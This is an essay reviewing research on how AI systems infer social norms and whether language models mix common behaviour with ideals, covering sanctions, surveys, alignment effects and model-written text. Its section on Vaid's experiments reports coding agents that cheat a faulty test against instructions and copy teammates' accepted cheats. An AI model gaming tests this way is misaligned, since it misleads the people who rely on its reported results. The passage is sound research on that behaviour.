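### Observations that separate the cases

The most direct evidence of a norm is a sanction. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines norms as behavior that conventional patterns of sanctioning support, so by that definition the residents who shout at swimmers help to make the rule a norm. Suppose residents shout at one swimmer in five where there is a norm, and at one in 200 where there isn't, because some people are irritable. A single shout multiplies the odds that there is a norm by 40. Each swimmer who passes without a shout multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.995, or about 0.8, so ten in a row reduce them to about a ninth.

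These figures assume that everyone can tell what the shouting is for. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, found that people who see the same punishment can reasonably draw opposite conclusions. Some may learn that the act was wrong, while others conclude that the authority is illegitimate.

Apologies and concealment are less direct evidence of a norm. A swimmer who apologizes to a passing resident, or who waits until dark, probably expects disapproval. But people also apologize for accidents and close the bathroom door without thinking they are doing anything wrong. Even when these signs do reflect a norm, they are evidence only of an injunctive norm, or what the group approves of, and the swimmer may still think the rule is silly.

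One can also watch what happens when the benefits change, though not every change is useful.

| Sunday | First village (no norm) | Second village (norm) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, as before | 62% | 62% |
| A café gives each swimmer a treat worth 1 | 82% | 82% |
| Cool weather halves the benefit of swimming | 56% | 32% |

The treat adds the same amount in both villages, so they still look alike. The cool weather separates them because half of 2.5 is a bigger loss than half of 0.5. If you know that the benefit has halved, you can work out both the benefit and the cost. In the second village the log-odds fall from 0.5 to −0.75. This drop of 1.25 is half the original benefit, so the benefit was 2.5 and the cost must be 2. Rawat and Rust report more generally that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify what they value, up to a constant.

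The calculation assumes that the weather doesn't change how much people mind breaking the norm. It also can't show that the cost of 2 comes from a norm, since an entrance fee or a rumor about a large pike could have the same effect. It would still help to know whether anybody shouts at people who break the supposed norm.

### The case for learning norms from behavior

Despite these problems, there is good reason to learn from what people do, because they often can't say what they want in enough detail. Nobody has a complete set of instructions for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer people's goals from their choices, assuming that people choose reasonably well. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn how travelers weigh factors such as distance, traffic, hills and scenery, and its route recommendations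 improved by 16–24%.

Drivers may avoid a street because it is ugly or because the residents object to through traffic. A system that recommends ordinary routes may not need that information, but the reason matters when a driver is late for a flight. Being late justifies putting up with an ugly street, but it may not justify annoying the residents.

Some methods therefore try to separate goals from restrictions. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) started from a known goal and inferred which restrictions best explained people's behavior, for example as they walked around an obstacle. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that such methods generally take the goal as known because different combinations of goals and restrictions can explain the same behavior. In the second village,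 someone who knew that the benefit was 2.5 could work out that the cost was 2. But someone who thought the benefit was 3.5 would get a cost of 3, because the whole error is added to the estimated cost of breaking the norm. The obstacle in Scobee and Sastry's study is also not a norm, since nobody disapproves of people who walk into it.

### How Bayesian rule induction works

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) designed a learner specifically to detect norms. It operates in a simulated world where agents gather apples. The apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many or let the river get dirty. Some agents are cleaners, some are farmers, and each has its own territory.

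The learner starts with a list of 68 possible rules and gives each a low probability. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's land. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river soon after it becomes more than 30% dirty.

For each rule, the learner predicts how the other agents would act if they knew the rule and followed it while otherwise pursuing their own interests. It assigns higher probability to actions that would benefit the agent more, using the same logistic form as in the reservoir example. After seeing what an agent does, it updates the probability of each rule using Bayes' theorem.

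Suppose a learner sees an agent walk past a neighbor's apples to pick some that are further away. As an illustration, say the chance of this detour is 80% if there is a rule against taking the neighbor's apples and 10% if there isn't. Each detour the learner sees multiplies the odds in favor of the rule by 8. If the learner initially thought the rule was 5% likely, one detour raises that to about 30%, a second to 77% and a third to 96%. Once the probability is high enough, the learner can follow the rule too.

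The detour is evidence of a norm because the agent has given up something it wanted. The method therefore avoids the identification problem by assuming that the learner already has a good idea of what the others want. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends looking for collective behavior that individual desires don't explain, which depends on the same knowledge. If the neighbor's apples were sour and the learner didn't know, it would mistake the agent's dislike of sour apples for obedience to a rule.

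Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner also assumes that everyone shares one set of rules, that the others are certain of it and that nearly all of them follow it. In the experiments, agents comply because breaking a rule they believe in carries an internal penalty, much like a guilty conscience, and no agent punishes another. The researchers chose this setup to study how agents learn the rules separately from why they obey them. But a community that obeyed only out of fear would make the same detours, so the learner couldn't tell whether the rule would survive if the fear ended.

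In the main test, the learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. After 300 steps it had learned an average of 83% of the real rules, meaning that it gave each of them a probability of at least 95%. However, only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, but others came from coincidences. For example, the learner concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty and so it never saw anyone move then.

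The learner also often failed to recognize a real duty because it was hard to fulfill. Farmers owed the cleaners apples, but a farmer had to chase a cleaner to deliver them and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this rule a probability of only about 0.4.

In another experiment, three learners each assumed that rules existed, though none had been established. They came to agree on several, many of which served no purpose. An agent that expects to find norms can read them into others' behavior and follow them, which gives the others evidence that the norms exist.

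People also seem to infer norms from how many group members do the same thing. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), participants thought a group was more likely to have a norm the more of its members they saw moving in straight lines.

### Later tests with sanctions

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether language models can learn norms when they can observe sanctions. It placed a model in a simulated community, such as a café, with one of 50 arbitrary norms. One norm might forbid using a certain door, and another might require people to queue in a zigzag. Whenever anyone broke the norm, a red X appeared on them, visible to everyone. The model had 200 steps to work out the norm and then had to complete new tasks without breaking it.

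The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 95.7% of its goals but got through only 55.3% of tasks without a violation. GPT-5.6 Sol got through 44.0%, which rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm rather than following it. The human figure of 88% counts only the best performance on each norm, so it shows that the tasks are possible, not how well a typical person does.

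The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from watching agents comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not come within six squares of a member of another group. It watched other agents come that close 173 times without a penalty, but revised the belief only after it received a penalty itself. By the reasoning about shouts at the reservoir, a few dozen of these moves should have been plenty of evidence against the belief.

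In ordinary life, sanctions are rarely as clear as a red X. People often just stop replying. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) recreated this in an experiment where a newcomer joined a group of models discussing exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol, and otherwise answered "No response." The researchers also gave the other members habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these habits along with the norm, and kept doing so when the researchers penalized it for unnecessary copying. In one case, its description of the norm included the right symbol, but also a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

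Li and colleagues got a different result when they added a habit of this kind to eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. This test was easier because the sanctions were visible and the model already knew the norms well. The newcomer in the other experiment was also a much smaller model, though it had help from others. Together the results suggest that a system can tell a group's rules from its habits when the sanctions are clear, and that vague sanctions make this much harder.

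### The case for asking people

The easiest way to find out whether villagers object to swimming is to ask them. You don't need to know how pleasant the water is, and you may learn opinions that people's behavior hides, as in pluralistic ignorance. But the answers depend on the question. If you ask whether swimming is normal, you may get a blend of how common it is and how good people think it is.

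*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it is safer to ask people only about facts and then apply the rule yourself. It used four invented codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people judged each item in each of two ways. One group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the three. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

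The rules depended only on the features, so the two methods should have given the same results. But the first method produced more violations, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% of the comments to 37.8% of the meals. Among the meals whose features people disagreed about most, the share was 63%.

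Some of this could come from how the researchers combined the answers. If people wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, 14% of harmless items will have at least one false report. But people who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. That comparison isn't perfect, because these people were choosing features to justify a verdict, and someone who has just said a meal is fine has little reason to add that it is sugary. Still, the researchers found no significant difference in a smaller check where people reported the features before giving the verdict.

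Knowing more about the context doesn't fully explain why people who saw the rule answered differently. When the researchers told another group that the question was, for example, whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, the results still differed from direct judgments. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. If so, people aren't necessarily confusing facts with norms, but may want more evidence before they call a skirt "short" if the wearer could get into trouble for it. Either way, an answer that sounds factual can depend on what people think will follow from it.

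The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels. Those trained on the factual labels were worse at predicting people's direct judgments, and more often flagged violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. This comparison treats the direct judgments as correct, which makes sense if the aim is to reproduce human judgment. A school that wanted to apply its sugar limit strictly might prefer the classifier trained on factual labels, though measuring the sugar would be better.

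Direct judgments also have problems, because a verdict can depend on whose answers one keeps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined the kind of ratings that developers use to train language models. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. This doesn't show that the remaining raters were right.

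They also point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Asking each rater twice won't reveal the difference, because each will answer consistently. Likewise, if one person always takes "normal" to mean "usual" and another always takes it to mean "all right", both will look reliable.

### Four questions instead of one

The remedy is to ask people separately what is average, ideal, normal and permissible when, for example, a guest arrives late for dinner at a friend's house.

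| Subject | Question | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | How many minutes late do guests usually arrive? | Predicting when guests will come |
| Ideal | How many minutes late would it be best to arrive? | Advising a guest who wants to please the host |
| Normality | How many minutes late is it normal to arrive? | Predicting what will seem odd, and what people mean by "normal" |
| Permissibility | What is the latest a guest can arrive without doing anything wrong? | Deciding when a complaint is fair |

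Suppose the answers are 20 minutes, 4, 12 and 30. You could not work out the last from the others, because what is permissible is a limit, and it can lie well beyond both the average and the ideal. A system that took 12 minutes as the limit would criticize the typical guest, whose 20 minutes is well within the 30 that people permit.

The answer about normality is also the hardest to use alone because, like the reservoir, it has an identification problem. You can't work out the average and the ideal from it, even if you know how much weight people give each. If they weight the two equally, a normal amount of 12 could come from an average of 20 and an ideal of 4, or from an average of 15 and an ideal of 9.

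Researchers need to ask respondents two questions about permissibility, one about their own view and one about their group's. A guest who wants to avoid offending anyone needs to know what the hosts in that town will tolerate. Someone who wants to know whether the custom is reasonable needs people's own opinions, though these are only evidence and don't settle the question.

Paired questions about what is likely and what should happen should otherwise have the same wording. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test language models, asking which of the same two equally qualified candidates was likely to get a job and which should get it. But in some scenarios, the "should" version also told the model that it must pick one candidate. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 with this instruction and 0.02 without it, where a positive score means that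 a model treats candidates equally more often when asked what should happen than when asked what is likely.

A few precautions follow from the other studies. Different people should answer the different questions, or the same people should answer them on different days. Respondents should be able to say that they have no opinion, and some should get the same question again later in different words. If the answers will help to decide who has broken a rule, respondents should see the rule and know what is at stake. It also helps to keep the whole spread of answers, since the average limit is 30 minutes both when everyone says 30 and when half the town says 10 and the other half says 50.

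The answers are most useful alongside a record of behavior. Arrival times can show whether people are right about the average. At the reservoir, if most residents say that swimming is wrong and 62% of them swim, swimming is probably a tempting violation. If they say that they don't mind swimming but regularly shout at swimmers, it would be worth asking why, since they may be objecting to the noise.

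## Whether language models mix the common with the ideal

Language models learn from very large amounts of text. In it, people describe what they do, what they wish they did and what they think others should do, and they call all three "normal". Developers first train a base model to predict such text. They then train it further on human instructions and preferences to produce an aligned model, and this training rewards answers that people approve of. Either stage could let ideals influence a model's answers about what is common.

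### Forty quantities and the number three

The most direct test copies the human studies of everyday amounts. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 about 40 quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. In separate conversations, they asked for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind. They then calculated how far the first number had moved from the average toward the ideal, using the same formula as for the amounts people consider normal.

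For hours of television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36, an ideal of 1.85 and a first number of 3.25, which is 7% of the way from the average to the ideal. The first number was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36 quantities with usable answers. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 3% of the time.

The individual answers make this result hard to believe.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number |
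|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 67 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Times checking a phone in a day | 79 | 22 | 3.6 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |

GPT-4 seems to have named a small number regardless of which quantity it was asked about. Of the 36 first numbers, 25 lay between 2 and 4. An answer of 3.7 calories counts as a shift toward the ideal because it is below the average of 2,400, even though it is also far below the ideal of 2,000. GPT-4 also gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 of the quantities, so for those any answer below the average counted. A program that answered "3" to every question would have shifted toward the ideal for 26 of the 36 quantities, two more than GPT-4 did.

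The final version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), mostly removes this problem from its main test, which covers 500 quantities. The researchers no longer requested a first number and just asked, for example, how many hours of television a person watches in a day. After they set aside 10 failures and 46 quantities with identical averages and ideals, 304 of the remaining 444 answers (68%) were on the ideal side of the average.

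However, the old answers are still in the appendix. When the researchers turned off the randomness in GPT-4's replies, 37 of its 40 first numbers were 2 or 3. The paper's claim that there is no correlation between the model's values and people's (−0.02) depends on these near-constant answers, so we can learn very little from it.

The new test also has a weakness: its question leaves out the word "average", so GPT-4 may have given the most common amount instead of the mean. Most people get no parking tickets in a year, so the most common number and the ideal are both below the mean, and giving the most common number would look like a shift toward the ideal. The paper lists the 500 quantities but not GPT-4's answers. Separate results for quantities whose ideal is above the average, such as trees planted, would help test this explanation, which predicts that those answers would shift away from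 the ideal.

The researchers ran the same test on several versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. The table shows the percentage of answers on the ideal side; chance would give 50%. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
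| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

All the base models except the smallest were reliably above 50%, so the cause of the pattern is present before alignment. Alignment strengthened the pattern in every pair. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) still lists the origin of the ideals as an open question.

### An invented hobby

The researchers also ran a more controlled experiment, modeled on the human study of "flubbing". They told GPT-4 about a hobby called "glubbing" and gave it the hours 100 people spent on it, which averaged about 45, with a grade beside each. The best grades went to the highest amounts in one version, the lowest in another, and those near the middle in a third. GPT-4 then either reported the average or picked a number to represent glubbing hours, 100 times for each version.

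| Best amount | Reported average | Picked number |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Middle | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |

The grades hardly affected the reported average but did affect the number GPT-4 picked. This is better evidence than the results for the 500 quantities because the distribution was similar each time, and a bias toward small numbers can't explain why the picked number rose when more was better. People showed a similar pattern with the invented hunting tools, mixing in the ideal only when asked for a normal length.

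The shift was much larger downward than upward, perhaps because the low version described serious health risks while the high version mentioned only benefits. The wording may also have contributed, since someone who has just read that doctors warn against long sessions might take "pick a number" as a request for a sensible amount. When the researchers told GPT-4 to make its number follow the distribution, the downward shift shrank from 8.5 hours to about 2. Other models were less consistent. Mixtral, an open model, picked numbers slightly above the average even when less was better, which the theory doesn't predict.

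An experiment with medical estimates is less convincing. GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 lists of symptoms, and 26 of its estimates differed from the average it gave in the direction of its ideal. But many of the differences were tiny. For sudden numbness, confusion, vision problems and loss of balance, it gave an average of 12.5 weeks, an ideal of 12 and an estimate of 12. A preference for whole numbers would also produce that estimate.

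### Good examples of teachers

The third test reused Bear and Knobe's 48 descriptions of things such as teachers, salads and grandmothers. GPT-4 rated how average, how ideal and how good an example each one was. The combined good-example score fell on the ideal side of the average in 39 of 46 cases. However, as in the human study, this score partly reflects the ambiguity of the phrase "good example".

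GPT-4 mixed the ideal into its ratings for "prototypical" considerably more than people did. People rated the dull teacher as more prototypical than the captivating one. GPT-4 rated the captivating teacher 6.5 and the dull one 4.5, although it rated the captivating teacher as far less average. Fitting the same kind of model as for the human ratings gives weights of about 0.6 for both the average and the ideal, compared with 0.8 for the average and 0.2 for the ideal in people's ratings.

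This is the paper's best evidence that the model's use of a word mixes the common with the ideal. But the result comes from one older model, tested on materials that researchers had published years earlier and that may have been in its training text.

### A blend or a single favorite answer

Sivaprasad and colleagues describe GPT-4's answers as samples, as if the model drew each one from a distribution that mixes likelihood and value. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that aligned models often don't draw from a distribution. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. The first numbers near 3 look like another default answer.

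GPT-4o could nevertheless describe distributions well. When the researchers told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time, but when they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, it gave 70% and 30%. They also compared its answers with people's on 100 questions from American surveys, using total variation distance, which is the share of answers one would have to change to make two distributions match. The distance was 0.46 when GPT-4o played one respondent at a time and 0.22 when it described all the respondents at once.

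The grades clearly influenced GPT-4's answer about glubbing, but given these findings, we can't conclude that it has a blended distribution of glubbing hours. It may instead give a single answer that seems suitable, and suitability may include being healthy. Asking a model for the average or the distribution is a better way to find out what it has learned about the average than asking it for a typical person.

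### Predicting players who retaliate

If alignment pulls a model toward what people approve of, an aligned model should be worse at predicting behavior that people disapprove of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and their aligned versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. People bargained over money, negotiated a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

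The researchers gave each model the game so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision, such as "accept" or "reject". A model won a comparison if its probabilities correlated better with what people did than the other model's. The researchers discarded comparisons where neither model predicted well or either one put too little probability on the allowed answers.

| Decisions | Base model won | Aligned model won |
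|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Trusting a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in games with several rounds. The comparisons are not all independent, since one family of models, Qwen, supplied 97 of them, but no family's aligned models had a consistent advantage across these games. The prompt format doesn't explain the result, because base models still won about five times as often as aligned models when both received plain text and when both received the aligned model's chat format.

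Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a normative bias. They think raters reward cooperative and fair answers, so alignment teaches a model what people endorse, whereas real players bluff and retaliate. A standard result about this kind of training shows how it could happen:

aligned probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β determines how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that a cheated player will retaliate and a 40% chance that the player will forgive. If raters' reward for forgiving is 1 higher than for retaliating, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of forgiving by e (about 2.7), which raises the probability of forgiving to 64%. The formula multiplies how common an answer is by a measure of how much people approve of it. The model that best fit what first comes to people's minds also multiplied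 frequency and goodness. So this kind of training would mix the two even if the base model kept them separate.

However, "normative" covers two different standards here. The researchers explain aligned models' better performance in one-shot games by noting that their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The correlation with the equilibrium averaged 0.41 for aligned models and 0.28 for base models. But the equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is to betray the other player, which raters would hardly consider cooperative and fair. An aligned model could be closer to equilibrium because further training made it better at solving textbook problems, without teaching it anything about what people approve of.

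Something other than norms could also explain the results in repeated games. A base model's only skill is continuing a text, and alignment may weaken that skill. In a repeated game, the text includes a transcript of earlier rounds, which shows how this particular player behaves. Aligned models won more comparisons than base models in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and trusting a seller, but lost from the second round onward. This timing fits both explanations, because by the second round there was a transcript to continue and players had something to retaliate for. If the aligned models were merely expecting people to be too nice, asking both kinds of model to predict a selfish player might have narrowed the gap, but it didn't help the aligned models, which lost 100 comparisons to 6.

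Players who behaved well throughout could help separate the explanations. If aligned models expect approved behavior, they should predict these players well. If aligned models have become worse at using the transcript, they should predict even consistently generous players less accurately than the models they are compared with.

### The preference for familiar text

Alignment could also favor the common directly, if the people who rate answers like text that seems familiar, a tendency known as typicality bias. This resembles the step from "common" to "right", except that raters judge sentences instead of behavior. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the bias in pairs of answers to the same prompt. Raters tended to favor the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning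 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues expressed this by adding a term to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

If α is zero, familiarity doesn't matter. The estimates of α were 0.57 using one base model to measure probability and 0.65 using another. Putting this reward into the formula for aligned models raises the base probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose two jokes are equally good and a base model tells them 60% and 40% of the time. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the power is 3, and the aligned model tells the first joke 77% of the time, only because the base model already told it more often.

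Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then choosing among them at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may not be essential. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), this method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. Jang and colleagues similarly found that a list of examples reproduced a distribution as well as stated probabilities did.

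If raters pass on their taste for predictable text through training, an aligned model should prefer such text when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had each model write very short stories at every stage of its training, and measured the stories' predictability as the average probability that a base model from the other family gave to each successive word or part of a word. Each model also judged which of two stories from the other family was better.

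Training made the stories 7–9% less surprising in one family and 24–25% less surprising in the other, but it hardly changed the models' judgments. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, and growth of more than about five points is unlikely even for the pairs that differed most. The trained judges did become more sensitive to the stories' length and order. One of them preferred a scrambled copy to the original 87% of the time when asked which story was more "creative".

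This suggests that a model can write more predictably without coming to judge predictable writing as better, at least in two small model families and for short stories. It doesn't refute typicality bias in human raters, whom Nik Khah and Bahreini did not study. Nearly all of the drop in surprise came when the models learned from example answers, before they learned from preferences between pairs of answers. That timing is stronger evidence against the idea that raters' taste is the main cause of narrower writing. Jang and colleagues likewise found that aligned models overused certain answers even in a family whose developers describe no training on human preferences.

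Further training does not always make a model's answers less varied. Skobelev and colleagues trained four models on real survey responses, and the variety of the models' answers came close to that of people's. On programming problems, some models started with less varied answers than people and others with more varied ones, and further training moved both groups toward the human level. The content of the training data seems to matter more than whether a model is trained further.

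### Predicting what people find appropriate

A model that confused the common with the appropriate might still predict people's judgments well, because the two usually go together. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 555 combinations of 37 behaviors and 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. For each combination, about 40 Americans had rated how appropriate the behavior was, from 0 to 9. The researchers asked the models to estimate the average rating.

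GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were closer to them than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were. Among later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%. The comparison favors the models, because they were estimating the average while the people were giving their own ratings. Someone who thinks it's fine to sing on a bus hasn't misjudged what others think. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a report of a shared norm. That may be true of belching at a job interview, but less obviously of praying aloud on a bus. It would be fairer to ask people to estimate the average too.

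GPT-4.5's largest errors were these:

| Behavior | GPT-4.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Reading in church | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Running at a football game | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Reading on a downtown sidewalk | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Running in one's own room | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Kissing at the movies | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Reading in class | 5.3 | 7.9 |
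| Drinking water at a job interview | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Writing at a job interview | 7.4 | 4.9 |

Some of these errors could come from treating common behavior as appropriate. GPT-4.5 gave too high a rating to kissing at the movies, which people often do, and too low a rating to waving to someone in one's own room, which people seldom do. But it also rated reading in class too low, though that is common, and running in one's own room too high, though that is presumably rare. A few scenarios are also ambiguous, since players are supposed to run at a football game and spectators are not.

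The models tended to make the same errors, so the cause is probably something they share, such as similar training text. Researchers could test whether commonness causes these errors by asking people how common each of the 555 combinations is. If models overrate behaviors that are more common than their appropriateness would suggest, they are probably relying on commonness. High accuracy alone can't show whether they are, because commonness by itself predicts appropriateness well.

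### Agents that see a teammate cheat

Language models increasingly work as agents that carry out tasks and can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether they copy cheating. Each agent had to write a program and submit it to some tests. Correct code failed one faulty test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the fault.

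When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code that labeled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid varied the number of cheats and their labels separately, which helps distinguish the effect of what others do from the effect of what the system approves. In GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86%, and three raised it only to 94%. Agents were far more likely to copy a cheat labeled as accepted than the same cheat with a different label or none. For one model, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told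 that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this.

Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, much as people break rules more readily when they see others break them with approval. But an accepted cheat also shows agents a method that works. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat may have been the only passing code an agent had seen. This would help explain why rejecting cheats did so little to prevent cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated. However, showing a lone agent a working cheat, without saying who wrote it, raised cheating only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, so permission and seeing a working method probably both matter.

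Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall share of cheats after three rounds from 30% to 12%. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely than others to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the habit seems to depend on still seeing the earlier conversation.

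These experiments measure conduct rather than judgment, since Vaid counted how many agents cheated and did not ask them to rate whether cheating was right. Some agents cited past records as evidence that the approach was acceptable, but a model's explanation may leave out the real causes of its behavior. People who learn that a bad act is common mostly change their view of what others accept, and agents could likewise cheat without judging cheating any differently. To find out, researchers could show the same records to agents that have no task to complete, and ask them separately whether the team accepts the cheat and whether the cheat is all right.

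### When models add to the record

Later models will learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates from other studies that people used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by the end of that year models had helped write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% of the text in corporate ones. If models' answers lean toward the ideal, the written record could gradually make people's behavior look better than it is.

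Suppose people watch four hours of television a day, everyone considers two hours ideal, and a model describes the typical person as watching an amount halfway between the recorded average and the ideal. The first model says three hours. If models write a fifth of the next record and people accurately report four hours in the rest, the recorded average becomes

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8

The next model's answer is 2.9 hours. As this repeats, the recorded average settles at about 3.78 hours, because most of the record still describes what people do. But if people also started to write or behave according to the latest record, the average would keep falling toward the ideal of two hours, with the gap shrinking by a tenth each time. The danger depends less on how much text models write than on whether the rest is still based on observation.

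People's sense of what is proper could also shift. For example, a record that exaggerated how many people exercise might make not exercising seem less acceptable. Typicality bias would instead make common phrases and opinions more common, whether or not they were good, and people might take the absence of rarer opinions as a sign that nobody holds them.

Only parts of this chain have evidence. Researchers have estimated how much text people write with help from models, and have found that some models' answers lean toward the ideal or the familiar. Liapis and Panagopoulos also cite experiments in which writing with a model made people's essays more alike, and one in which a model that favored one side of a debate shifted its users' stated opinions. These are mostly effects within a single session. Nobody has shown that text from models has changed a norm in a whole community, and Liapis and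 Panagopoulos present their own account as conceptual. They point out that the outcome also depends on which suggestions people keep. For example, someone who knows how much television the neighbors watch may delete a suggested figure of three hours.

A study of this would need a measure of behavior that doesn't come from text, such as readings from television meters. Researchers could then check whether written descriptions of how much television people watch have moved away from those readings and toward the ideal since 2022, and whether people's views of what is acceptable changed afterward. They would also need a comparison group of topics that models seldom write about, because descriptions and opinions would change somewhat even without models.
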